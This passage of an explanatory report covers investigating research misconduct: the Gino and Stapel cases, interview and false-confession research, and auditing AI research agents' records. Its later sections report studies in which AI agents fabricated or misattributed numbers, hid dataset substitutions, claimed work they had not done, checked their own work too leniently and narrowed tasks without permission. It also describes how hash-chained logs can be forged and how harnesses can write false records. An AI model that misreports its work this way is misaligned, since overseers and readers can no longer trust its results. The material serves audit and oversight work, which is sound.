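One of her explanations is still in dispute. In October 2023 Gino announced that she had found the correct data file for the 2012 study and that it matched the published results. Harvard alleges that she fabricated it. Its expert found that the last-saved date stored in the spreadsheet was September 2023, but the date in the laptop's file catalog was July 2010. Copying a file can make the catalog date later than the spreadsheet's date but not earlier, so the expert concluded that someone had backdated the file. In a 2021 copy of the laptop, a file with the same name in the same folder had different contents. Gino has sworn that her file is genuine and that she found it in the summer of 2023 among materials from her former office. Harvard's counterclaim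 for defamation and its motion over alleged destruction of evidence are pending.

### Diederik Stapel: testimony where there were no original data

The social psychologist Diederik Stapel, of Tilburg University in the Netherlands, made up whole data sets, so investigators often had no original to compare with the published version. *Flawed Science* (2012), the final report on the case, describes his usual method. He designed a study with a colleague or doctoral student, took the questionnaires away, claimed that contacts had administered them at schools, and came back with a finished data file. His co-authors then analyzed it in good faith.

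In the summer of 2011, three junior researchers took their suspicions to the head of the department. They could describe things that no file recorded, such as that nobody else ever saw the data being collected. According to the profile *The Mind of a Con Man* (Bhattacharjee, 2013), Stapel told one student who asked for raw data that he no longer had it. *Flawed Science* also records that other young researchers and two professors had noticed oddities earlier, but no investigation followed.

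Stapel at first denied everything. According to Bhattacharjee, Stapel then went to Utrecht's railway station to look for a place that matched an experiment he claimed to have run there. He couldn't find one, and soon confessed. Someone who lies about a specific place or person has to find or invent evidence that fits the lie, which is one good reason for interviewers to ask for details.

Stapel's confession did not establish which papers were fraudulent. The three universities where he had worked each set up a committee, chaired by Willem Levelt for Tilburg, Ed Noort for Groningen and Pieter Drenth for Amsterdam. The committees interviewed his collaborators, collected surviving data files, and had statisticians look for duplicated values, implausibly large effects and a suspicious lack of missing answers. Little data survived from his earlier years, so they had to assess many older papers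 from the published statistics.

According to the University of Groningen (2011), the committees reported in October 2011 that at least thirty articles contained fictitious data and that Stapel had committed the fraud alone. A year later, they had examined all 137 of his publications. Levelt counted 55 fraudulent papers, 10 more with serious evidence of fraud, and 10 at least partly fraudulent dissertations by Stapel's students, who had not known about the fraud.

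Univers' *Levelt* (2012) reports that the committees blamed a culture of poor science for letting the fraud go unnoticed. An opinion piece, Univers' *The Levelt critique of social psychology is “sloppy science”*, objected that nobody had drawn this conclusion about physics after Schön, and that journal reviewers see only isolated papers by a fraudster. The second point is a fair defense of reviewers, and it also helps explain why the junior researchers succeeded, since they had seen the same convenient arrangement in one study after another.

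### Lie detection and the timing of evidence

Committee members probably can't tell from someone's manner whether they are lying, though they may believe they can. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports in which 24,483 people had judged, without special equipment, whether others were lying. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognized 61 percent of the truthful statements and 47 percent of the lies, and police officers and other professionals did no better than students.

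These figures imply that people judge liars to be lying 47 percent of the time and truthful people to be lying 39 percent of the time, a ratio of only 1.2. If a committee thought guilt and innocence equally likely before an interview, an impression that the respondent was lying should raise its estimate of the probability of guilt from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

One criticism of this research is that most of the judges watched strangers tell lies of little consequence and could not ask them anything. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) had experts question students who might have cheated in a trivia game. One expert judged all 33 students correctly, and five others were right in about 98 percent of 89 interviews. The experts knew the situation well and could press for answers, so their task was closer to a misconduct interview. Their success supports asking informed questions but not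 reading faces.

It also matters when interviewers reveal their evidence. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) had half of 82 mock suspects commit a staged theft. Each of 82 police trainees then interviewed one suspect and had some evidence against that person. Half of the trainees had learned to ask for a full account first, with questions that covered the evidence without revealing it. The trained group judged 85 percent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 percent for the untrained group. Guilty suspects tended to deny or avoid facts that they didn't realize the interviewer could check, while innocent suspects usually volunteered them.

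Later studies have also found an advantage, though not always at that level. Luke, Hartwig and colleagues (2016) ran a similar test with 59 experienced American officers. Those with the training reached 65 percent accuracy, compared with 43 percent for those without it.

A misconduct committee can use the same method, for example by asking a respondent how the data got from the survey platform to the published table, and who handled them, before showing the respondent the assistant's email with the clean file attached. The method will probably work less well than in laboratory studies, because a respondent receives written notice of the allegations and may already have read a detailed blog post about them. A respondent may also have honestly forgotten a file from ten years ago, so a contradiction with the record is a reason to ask another question before inferring deceit.

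### False confessions

Innocent people sometimes confess, and some come to believe their own confessions, so an admission alone does not settle an inquiry. Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, asked students to type letters on a computer and warned them not to touch the ALT key, which would supposedly crash it. The computer then crashed by design, and an experimenter accused them of hitting the key. All were innocent, yet 69 percent signed a confession. Among those who had typed fast and heard a false witness claim to have seen them do it, everyone signed, 65 percent privately believed they were guilty, and 35 percent invented details of how it had happened.

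The students could easily believe they had pressed the wrong key by accident, and confessing had almost no consequences for them. Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs (2003) repeated the experiment with a financial penalty for confessing, and 82 percent of the 34 students still signed a confession.

Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) studied deliberate academic wrongdoing. Students solved some problems with a partner and others alone. In half of the sessions, the partner, who worked for the experimenters, asked for forbidden help. The experimenter later accused every student of cheating. In some interviews, the experimenter played down the seriousness of the offense, offered a deal, or did both.

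| Interview tactics | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Playing down the offense and offering a deal | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

The pressure produced more confessions and made each one much weaker evidence.

In research cases, assistants may be the most at risk of making a false admission. Someone who cleaned hundreds of files as a student could sincerely agree, years later, that they "must have" made a mistake in one of them, especially if a famous professor has already suggested it. Investigators should therefore ask anyone who admits to something for details the interviewers haven't mentioned, and check those details against the files, as the Dutch committees did with Stapel's papers.

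### Why human testimony carries weight

Human testimony is still useful, even though people are poor at spotting lies. Witnesses remember things that nobody wrote down. Stapel's students knew that no one besides him had met the people who supposedly handed out the questionnaires. Memories fade and mix with what people hear later, so a recollection of last month's events generally deserves more trust than a recollection of events in 2010, and an email written in 2010 deserves more than either.

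A researcher caught lying can also lose a job or a degree, and lying under oath in court is a crime. A court can order reluctant witnesses to answer, which a university committee cannot do with outsiders. In Gino's lawsuit, a judge ordered her husband to answer a question about the disputed file after he had declined to. Honest people have little to fear from the penalties for lying, but someone who has already committed fraud may lose as much by admitting it as by being caught in another lie. Testimony is therefore most persuasive when it goes against the speaker's own interests, as when the three whistleblowers at Tilburg accused a powerful professor in their own department. Gino's co-authors, by contrast, had a stake in the data they vouched for, because their names were on the papers too.

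Several witnesses are better than one if they have separate interests and have not compared stories. If an assistant and a co-author who barely know each other both say the same person prepared the final file, either they are right or they independently made the same mistake. Six colleagues who all trusted the same finished spreadsheet provide little more evidence than one, because they share a single source.

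An account that stays the same over months is more credible than one that changes to fit each new piece of evidence. But a liar can rehearse, and an honest person may remember more on a second attempt, so the reason an account changed matters more than whether it changed. According to the forensic firm's report, Harvard said that Gino had identified the Qualtrics file as the original data for the 2020 study. She later suggested that someone had tampered with the file, a substantial change that came after the comparison had produced evidence against her.

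### Sharing transcripts with the respondent

The respondent's students and assistants often know the most about a suspect data set, but they depend on the respondent for references and future jobs. The 2024 federal rule entitles respondents to the transcripts of witness interviews. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* (2024), by three research integrity specialists including a former director of the Office of Research Integrity, warns that this could discourage junior scientists from testifying against senior colleagues. Institutions may redact transcripts, but if only one person ran the experiment, the respondent can identify the witness even with the name removed. In some cases, according to the article, only a summary or very heavy redaction could protect the witness.

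The Gino case shows that these risks are real. Byrne (2024) reports in *Harvard Business School Will Make Its Investigation Report On Francesca Gino Public* that a federal judge granted Harvard's motion to release the committee's report. The public version hid the witnesses' names, but Byrne pointed out a few days later that the backgrounds they gave in their interviews made them easy to identify. The school had told those witnesses that even the fact of the interview was confidential. It is unknown how many potential witnesses such risks deter.

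Respondents have a strong claim to the transcripts all the same. A witness may be mistaken about a date, hold a grudge, or be shifting blame, and the respondent is often the only person who knows enough to point this out. The 2024 rule has also made the institution's record more important. Respondents who appealed a federal finding could previously cross-examine witnesses at a hearing, but the judge now considers only the written record and the briefs, according to Thaler, Abid and colleagues in *New HHS Research Misconduct Rules Bring Seismic Changes*. Under that rule, Imanishi-Kari could not have challenged the Secret Service examiners as she did in the 1990s, during six weeks of hearings.

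When a finding depends on what a witness remembers, the respondent should be able to read the testimony, because nobody can answer testimony they haven't read. Committees can still limit the harm of disclosing it. They can take the respondent's detailed account before handing over the transcripts, so that the respondent cannot fit a story to them. They can also use a junior witness mainly to learn where to look. If an assistant mentions that she emailed the clean file on a Friday afternoon, the committee can retrieve the email from the server and base its finding on that.

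## Securing the records of an AI agent's run

Investigators try to take custody of a researcher's records before the researcher learns of the allegation. A research agent's records also need to be secured quickly because the agent often works in the folder that holds its results, and it may overwrite an output file or delete a failed run just by continuing its task. An investigator should stop the agent's jobs, or at least copy everything to storage the agent cannot write to, before asking anyone about the suspect result.

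### What to preserve

The investigator first needs the prompts and standing instructions, because they establish what the task was. If they told the agent to report the best of ten runs, the agent was following instructions when it did so, though the lab may have misled its readers. The investigator then needs the exact model version and settings, the execution log, and any written reasoning that the harness saved, though the value of that reasoning as evidence is uncertain.

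An experiment's numerical result depends on the code, the data, the random seed and the computing environment. Most labs keep code in Git, a program that stores successive versions as dated "commits". A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of a model's training examples, so changing the seed can change the accuracy. The environment includes the hardware and the versions of all software libraries. Labs often package the software as a container image, a file from which another machine can recreate it. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) recommends having software capture all of this during the run, because notes kept by hand make it hard to tell which configuration produced a result.

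*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83 percent had released code, but only 38 percent had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Labs may still have the unpublished records, so an investigator should ask for them.

The next records to secure are raw outputs, abandoned runs and drafts. Abandoned runs show how many attempts came before the published result, as discarded runs in a laboratory notebook do. Drafts can show when a number changed.

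Finally, the investigator needs a list of every human intervention. Someone who told the agent halfway through to switch data sets shares responsibility for the result and is an obvious person to interview. The agent may also have undone an intervention. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of a later autonomous step overwriting a human correction.

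The table below assumes a common arrangement in which the agent can run commands and edit files in its project folder.

| Record | Who usually writes it | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | The lab's staff, with the harness storing them | Yes, if they are in the project folder, but not the model provider's copy |
| Model version and settings | The harness or the model provider | Rarely |
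| Execution log | The harness | Only if it can write to the place where the harness keeps the log |
| Code history | The agent, using Git | Yes, unless another server holds a copy |
| Data versions | The supplier, then the agent when it cleans or divides the data | Yes for working copies, no for originals stored elsewhere |
| Random seeds | The agent's code | Yes |
| Software environment | The lab's container image, or a list the agent compiles | Yes for the list, usually not for the lab's image |
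| Raw outputs | The experiment's code, which the agent wrote | Yes |
| Abandoned runs | The agent's notes and the computing cluster's list of jobs | It can omit them from its notes, but usually not from the cluster's list |
| Drafts | The agent | Yes, unless someone saved earlier copies |
| Human interventions | The harness for typed messages, people or the agent for the rest | Yes, if the agent keeps the list |

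Where the agent could have altered a record, the investigator should look for a second copy or a different record of the same event. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that made one Git commit for each hypothesis it accepted and removed the code for rejected hypotheses from its working files. Reconstructing the rejected hypotheses therefore depended on a research log that the agent itself wrote. But every computing job also sent its training curves to an outside tracking service, so an investigator could compare that service's list of jobs with the log and find any experiment missing from the log.

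### Experiment trackers

An experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, stores the settings, scores and output files of each run. A researcher or agent normally adds a few lines to the experiment's code to send this information to the tracker. An entry might contain the run number 12, the seed 7, the code version and an accuracy of 71 percent. An investigator can sort hundreds of such entries by date or score and see where the published run falls.

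A tracker stores whatever the code sends it, including accuracy on the training data that the agent's code has mislabeled "test accuracy". The lab also controls the tracker account. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) points out that authors decide what to log and which runs to share, and can change the logs before sharing them.

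A tracker also does not check the paper. Ding and colleagues observe that nothing in the tracker forces anyone to compare the agent's report with the logged run. The logged result can be 71 percent and the published one 78 for years without any warning.

Even accurate entries can support a bad comparison. If an agent tests a new method on one version of a data set and the old method on another, both runs may be valid and fully documented, but the difference between their scores is weak evidence about the methods. *Verify, Don't Trust* (2026) describes a program that checks whether two compared runs used the same data, evaluation code and other components, apart from differences the approved plan allows.

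### Provenance graphs

Trackers mostly describe individual runs. A provenance graph connects the runs, so an investigator can trace a number in a paper back through them. The usual standard is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *PROV Primer* distinguishes provenance from other descriptive information, such as an image's size, which does not explain where the image came from.

PROV has three basic categories. An entity is a thing such as a data file, an activity is a process such as an evaluation, and an agent is a person, organization or piece of software with responsibility for an activity. Named relations link them. A small graph for one result could contain these statements:

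- *Evaluation 12* used *test set, version 3*.
- *Evaluation 12* used *trained model 12*.
- *Scores file 12* was generated by *evaluation 12*.
- *Evaluation 12* was associated with *the research agent*.
- *The accuracy in the paper* was derived from *scores file 12*.

An investigator who doubts the reported accuracy would follow the last statement to the scores file, then the third to the evaluation, and then the first two to the test set and the model. If the graph linked the competing method's score to version 2 of the test set, the investigator would find that the comparison was unfair.

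PROV predates today's AI agents and has no specific category for a prompt or a call to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds these categories and demonstrates them on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an AI agent chooses settings for each layer and each choice influences the next. If a layer comes out badly, a researcher can use the graph to trace earlier decisions back to the prompts and sensor data behind them. The test was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

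Once a run's provenance graph exists, a lab can hand it over in a usable form. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) describes one such format, Workflow Run RO-Crate, which packages the provenance with the run's inputs, outputs and code. Such tools are not yet routine, and *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) says provenance for agents' work is only beginning to mature.

PROV also has a limited vocabulary for scientific argument. It can express that a paragraph came from a scores file, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that PROV has no direct way to express that the scores support or contradict the paragraph. And a graph covers only the steps that the software captured. If someone changes a value in the scores file by hand in a spreadsheet program, the graph may not record the change.

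### Keeping the agent's notebook separate from the log

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free AI research assistant of the same name that keeps two records. The agent writes the first, a notebook of hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. To revise an entry, it must add a new one, and the old entry stays visible with a line through it. The application keeps the second, a log of the files that each of the agent's tool calls read or changed, with a "fingerprint" computed from each file's contents. The agent has no tool for writing to this log.

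The application labels each link between a step and a file by the evidence for it. A link is "observed" if the tool named the file or if comparing the folder before and after a command revealed the change. It is "inferred" if a neighboring step could have made the change instead, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's own statement. The application also uses the fingerprints to detect outdated citations. If the agent redraws a figure after fixing a bug, the application flags any notebook entry that describes the earlier version.

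This separation is a good model for other systems, but the log omits random seeds, library versions and jobs run on rented remote computers. The log is a plain-text file in the project folder, and the agent runs commands with the researcher's permissions, so an investigator should still prefer a copy stored elsewhere. Brueckner and the other authors work for the company that makes the software.

### Plans and append-only records

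An agent can commit its plan to Git before starting an experiment, so the investigator can later compare the plan with what the paper reports. A dated plan makes it harder to change the criteria for success after seeing the results. Keita and Homan caution that a plan does not show that the reported numbers came from an actual run.

The most practical specification for such records comes from an experiment in which AI agents chose their own research questions. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had each agent keep append-only records, meaning that it could add entries but not change old ones. They consisted of:

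- plans and the reasons for choosing a topic, committed before the experiments that relied on them
- a timeline of events, including every input from a human or from a second AI agent that managed the run
- each claim in the paper, with its evidence and a note of whether it was exploratory
- every call to another AI model through its programming interface, with the request, response and cost
- a description of the environment, including the deadlines
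- Git tags marking the first draft and the final version, and a fingerprint of every file
- a single command that regenerated the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model

An AI reviewer with access to these records found a serious problem in one of the five studies. The agent was testing whether a new kind of satellite data helped to match similar wetlands. Before seeing the results, it had written and committed a rule for when to qualify its conclusion. Without that commit, nobody could have shown that the rule came first. Control tests with scrambled data then produced changes as large as those from the real data, but the draft's abstract presented the improvement without applying the rule. After the reviewer noticed this, the agent revised the paper to state that it had not established an improvement attributable to the satellite data.

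The records also contained mistakes. In three of the five runs, the software shortened the agent's conversation to save space, and the agent then mistook an old instruction to resume work for a new one and extended its own deadline by as much as 260 seconds. Fujimura took all times from the managing agent's records instead. The research agent kept its records in its own directory, so they are more like a conscientious researcher's notebook than an instrument file, and they benefit from the same kind of outside check as a notebook.

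### Hash chains and signatures

Append-only is just a rule unless something reveals when somebody breaks it. A hash chain can do this. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a code of fixed length, and changing a single character produces a different code. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log in which the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

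hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁), with h₀ = "GENESIS"

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its code, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The first entry has no previous code, so the word "GENESIS" takes its place.

Suppose an agent's log has three entries, and someone later changes the accuracy in the second from 71 to 78 percent. The codes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Code stored at the time | Code recomputed after the edit |
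|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 12 starts with seed 7 | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | Run 12 accuracy is 71 percent (edited to 78) | 7be2 | 5f03 |
| 3 | Run 12 ends | 19d0 | c886 |

A checking program recalculates the codes in order and reports entry 2 as the first mismatch. The forger could replace the stored code 7be2 with 5f03, but entry 3 would then fail, because its stored code depends on 7be2. Replacing that code too would make the chain consistent again. An investigator could then detect the forgery only with a copy of the original final code, 19d0, kept where the forger could not reach it. A lab should therefore deposit the latest code with an outside party at regular intervals. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain for this.

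A digital signature adds a secret key. Only the holder of the key can sign a record, but anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Keita and Homan propose that an independent service hold the secret key, because authors who hold it can sign whatever they like. Software observing the run would compile a record R, including fingerprints of the code and settings, the reported scores and the hardware activity. The service would then produce the signature σ = Sign(Hash(R)), which would become invalid if anyone changed one digit of a score.

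The K-Veritas system also registers every observed run, including failed and interrupted ones. The final record therefore shows how many observed runs there were and how many the authors kept, but it leaves out any runs they carried out without the observer. A determined cheat could also write a program that keeps the processors busy and then prints made-up numbers.

Signing can cover individual actions as well. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a scheme in which the software running the agent signs a receipt for each tool call. If the agent reports that a search returned five results and the receipt records three, a program can detect the difference. It can also detect a claimed call that has no receipt.

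### A valid chain can protect a false record

*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of logs on a scale from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. Even a signed log may contain false entries or omit events, because hashes and signatures only show that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records of a coding harness called aider, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

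Records can be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs of the unmodified software, this or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of the records, all of which looked orderly and complete.

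Careful reading is a poor way to detect tampering with records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anyone had changed them. One model flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the untouched ones. Another caught 85 percent of the altered records but also flagged 42 percent of the untouched ones. A panel of human readers flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the untouched ones.

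A second record made by separate software worked far better. The researchers placed a logging program between the harness and the model, and also logged every process the harness started and every file it changed. A program then compared this ledger with the harness's own record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a change. In 84 runs for which the researchers had fixed the comparison rules in advance, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. It worked even when the harness gave the model the same false information that it wrote in its record. When the researchers made a harness report failed software tests as passed, the ledger exposed all 11 cases because it had stored the success or failure signal that each test program sends when it ends.

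None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. For now, then, an investigator will usually have to assemble a second record from other sources, such as the computing cluster's job list or the model provider's bills.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains that one well-documented exception disproves a claim that the agent logged every experiment, but confirming the claim requires independent records from a system that every experiment had to use. If the cluster lists 41 jobs and the agent's signed log lists 40, somebody ran an unlogged job, but it may not have been the agent. In Zhao's parallel example, a mail server lists four emails from an agent's account and the agent's valid, signed log lists three. A person could have sent the fourth from the same account, so another record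 is needed to identify the sender.

### Making a run cheap to check

Even when a lab has preserved everything, an investigator may need weeks to check it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a research agent as auditable if independent reviewers can check whether its claims are correct with far less effort than it took to produce them. Reviewers may use only the agent's output, a structured provenance graph and the cited sources. A system fails if they have to repeat its experiments or reconstruct its reasoning from logs.

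The definition responds to cases such as one involving The AI Scientist, an automated research system. The system tried to reduce the computing power needed to train a model, found a method that was more accurate but used more computing power, and still reported an improvement in efficiency. Outside evaluators spent hours going through its code and logs to work out what had happened.

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures. Their example is a report that makes three claims, based on four sources, about whether looking up documents makes a language model more accurate.

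| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to their sources, divided by all claims | 1 of 3 (0.33) |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim, divided by all citations | 1 of 4 (0.25) |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts in the evidence that the report discloses, divided by all such conflicts | 0 of 2 (0) |
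| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to check a claim | Requires a trial with experts |

To calculate soundness, a reviewer or program scores from 0 to 1 how strongly each source supports its claim, and counts the citation if the score exceeds a threshold (0.5 in the example). Coverage and soundness need separate measures because a claim can trace back to a real document that doesn't support it.

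These measures are meant for agents that write reports from published literature, but they also suit experiments if output files take the place of documents. They would not catch a competent forgery, because coverage and soundness can both equal 1 when an agent invents a scores file and links every claim to it. The measures are therefore only as trustworthy as the records under the graph. The ban on repeating experiments is reasonable for routine review, since few reviewers have the time, but a misconduct inquiry may have to repeat one.

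### Records that the investigator cannot reach

A model provider that is not under investigation may still keep its own copy of each request and reply. These copies are some of the best evidence because neither the agent nor the lab can edit them. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and each matched their ledger exactly. They were able to do this because they had made the calls themselves and had the reference number for each. An outside investigator will normally need the lab's cooperation, and should ask for the copies early in case the provider deletes them on a schedule.

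Vendors of research software may also hold records that never reach the lab's folders. Brueckner and colleagues gave 20 research tasks to Anthropic's Claude Science and found that none of the 20 results folders described the software environment. According to Anthropic's documentation, the application stores that information internally, but the researchers did not look there. An investigator who received only the exported folders could wrongly conclude that no such record existed. Another product, Biomni Lab, runs the analysis on the vendor's computers, and the setting the researchers tested does not identify the model used, so even the lab may be unable to name it.

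Keita and Homan designed their observer never to read the data set, so that a hospital could certify a result without exposing confidential patient records. The certifier therefore cannot find copied blocks of values like those Carlisle found in clinical trial spreadsheets. To look for them, the investigator would still need supervised access to the data.

European Union law will require some of these records, but perhaps not from research agents. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Zhao reports that this duty starts on December 2, 2027 for one group of systems and on August 2, 2028 for another. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A university that buys access to a research agent would do better to specify those records in the contract,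 along with who keeps each one, for how long, and whether an investigator may have a copy.

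## Tracing an agent's reported results to the runs behind them

Once the records are secured, an investigator can take a number from the agent's paper and work back to the run that produced it. If the paper reports an accuracy of 78 percent for a new method, the investigator looks for a run with that score, checks that it tested the new method on the stated data, and looks for other runs that the paper omits. Reviewers at journals and conferences rarely do this, because they work mainly from the manuscript.

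### Faults that the paper does not reveal

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much an auditor misses by reading only the paper. They took projects from two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and looked for four faults:

- choosing an easy or unrepresentative benchmark, meaning a standard data set for comparing methods
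- data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training
- reporting whichever measure of success looks best
- trying several methods on the test data and reporting only the winner

For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. An LLM judge (a language model that grades or audits another system's work) then decided whether each project had the fault. The judge always received written detection rules. In one condition it saw only the paper, and in the other it also saw the code and execution logs.

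| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct from paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Favorable choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the winner | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the judge got almost nothing useful from the papers. The judge's F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75 when it had the logs and code. This score combines the share of faulty projects the judge caught with the share of its accusations that were correct.

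The researchers had planted some of the faults. To create a leak, for example, they changed an agent's code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. An agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Even with the full records, the judge flagged 30 percent of the sound projects as faulty. If only one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct, so an investigator should treat each one as a reason to open the log.

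Both agents also produced misleading papers on their own. In one test, Luo and colleagues gave them data in which 30 percent of the labels were wrong, so even a perfect method could score only about 70 percent. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 97 percent in one run and 100 percent in another. It had cut the data set down or generated a new one, rather than training on the test data, and its papers did not always mention the change. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and disclosed neither.

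### 135 papers by nine agents

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) audited much newer agents in *Into the Unknown*. Scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One follow-up was to measure how much hardware noise a quantum method could tolerate before its output failed. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers with accompanying code and logs.

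The agents' instructions included a rule that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times if they stopped early.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times, answering questions in three stages that covered integrity, completeness, and whether the work met the scientist's standard. A submission had to pass every question in a stage to pass that stage. None of the 135 submissions passed all three, and 114 failed on integrity. GPT-6 Astra also powered one of the nine agents, and that agent had the best results.

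| Agent's model | Passed integrity (of 15) | Numbers contradicted the records | Paper and code did not match | Claimed work that was not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
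| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| All agents | 21 | 85 | 90 | 68 |

A submission could have more than one problem. Less common problems were using data during development that the agent should have kept for the final test (23 submissions), misleading comparisons or conclusions (21), misreported results for the older method (15), and results typed into the code but presented as computed (2).

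Because passing every question is demanding, Lee and colleagues also counted submissions that passed at least 90 percent of the integrity questions. This raised the count to 13 of 15 for GPT-6 Astra and to 9 each for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents still had no submissions that qualified, so a single slip per paper cannot explain their failures.

Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation or a training log for each random seed. Lee and colleagues counted this as incompleteness, not as an integrity failure. The gaps still limit what an investigator can trace. For example, an investigator who has logs for only six of ten seeds cannot confirm the average reported over all ten.

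In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 540 of the judge's gradings to see how submissions failed. Submissions failed 52 percent of the questions about whether the code matched the paper and 38 percent of those about whether numbers were traceable, but only 1 percent of those about results typed into the code. In one typical failure, the paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. In others, an agent claimed to have run ten seeds but had run nine, or described a term in a physical model that its final simulation never applied.

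These failures range from a missing tenth seed, which may barely change an average, to a missing physical term, which could make the whole result meaningless. Each of the 114 papers contains at least one unreliable statement about the work, but many would not meet the definition of research misconduct even if a person had written them.

Run length does not seem to explain the integrity failures, even though longer runs leave more records to confuse. Submissions that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed, but the link disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for which agent did the work and on which task.

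### A completeness check that missed four experiments

Lee and colleagues also read the detailed records of 64 runs to find out how the agents went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. The researchers call this lenient self-verification. In 34 runs the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but used wording to get around the problem instead of fixing it, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

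Claude Fable 5 gave the clearest example of an agent checking its own work too leniently. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, 6 and 7, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included these families only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, and took the list of expected experiments from the launcher. The checker therefore reported "41/41" runs complete with no missing outputs, even though all four planned experiments at setting 6 were missing. The agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews.

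An investigator could repeat this mistake by comparing the finished runs with the agent's list of scheduled runs, because both would contain the same 41 experiments. The investigator has to compare the finished runs with the original plan, which is one reason to secure a copy of the plan with a reliable date.

GPT-5.6 Sol made a different kind of mistake, which Lee and colleagues count as giving up too early. Its new method for modeling materials beat the older one in one test but did worse when fitted to the full data set. The method also missed its target for data efficiency and performed worse on three other materials. After many attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged these failures, wrote the paper around them and checked that its records were complete. Giving up too early is a scientific shortcoming, but an honest researcher should report disappointing results, and an integrity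 inquiry has no reason to object to that.

### Fabricated or misattributed numbers

When the records do not support a number, the agent may have fabricated it, or it may have attributed a real number to the wrong experiment, metric or run. The judge's verdicts do not distinguish fabrication from misattribution, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand.

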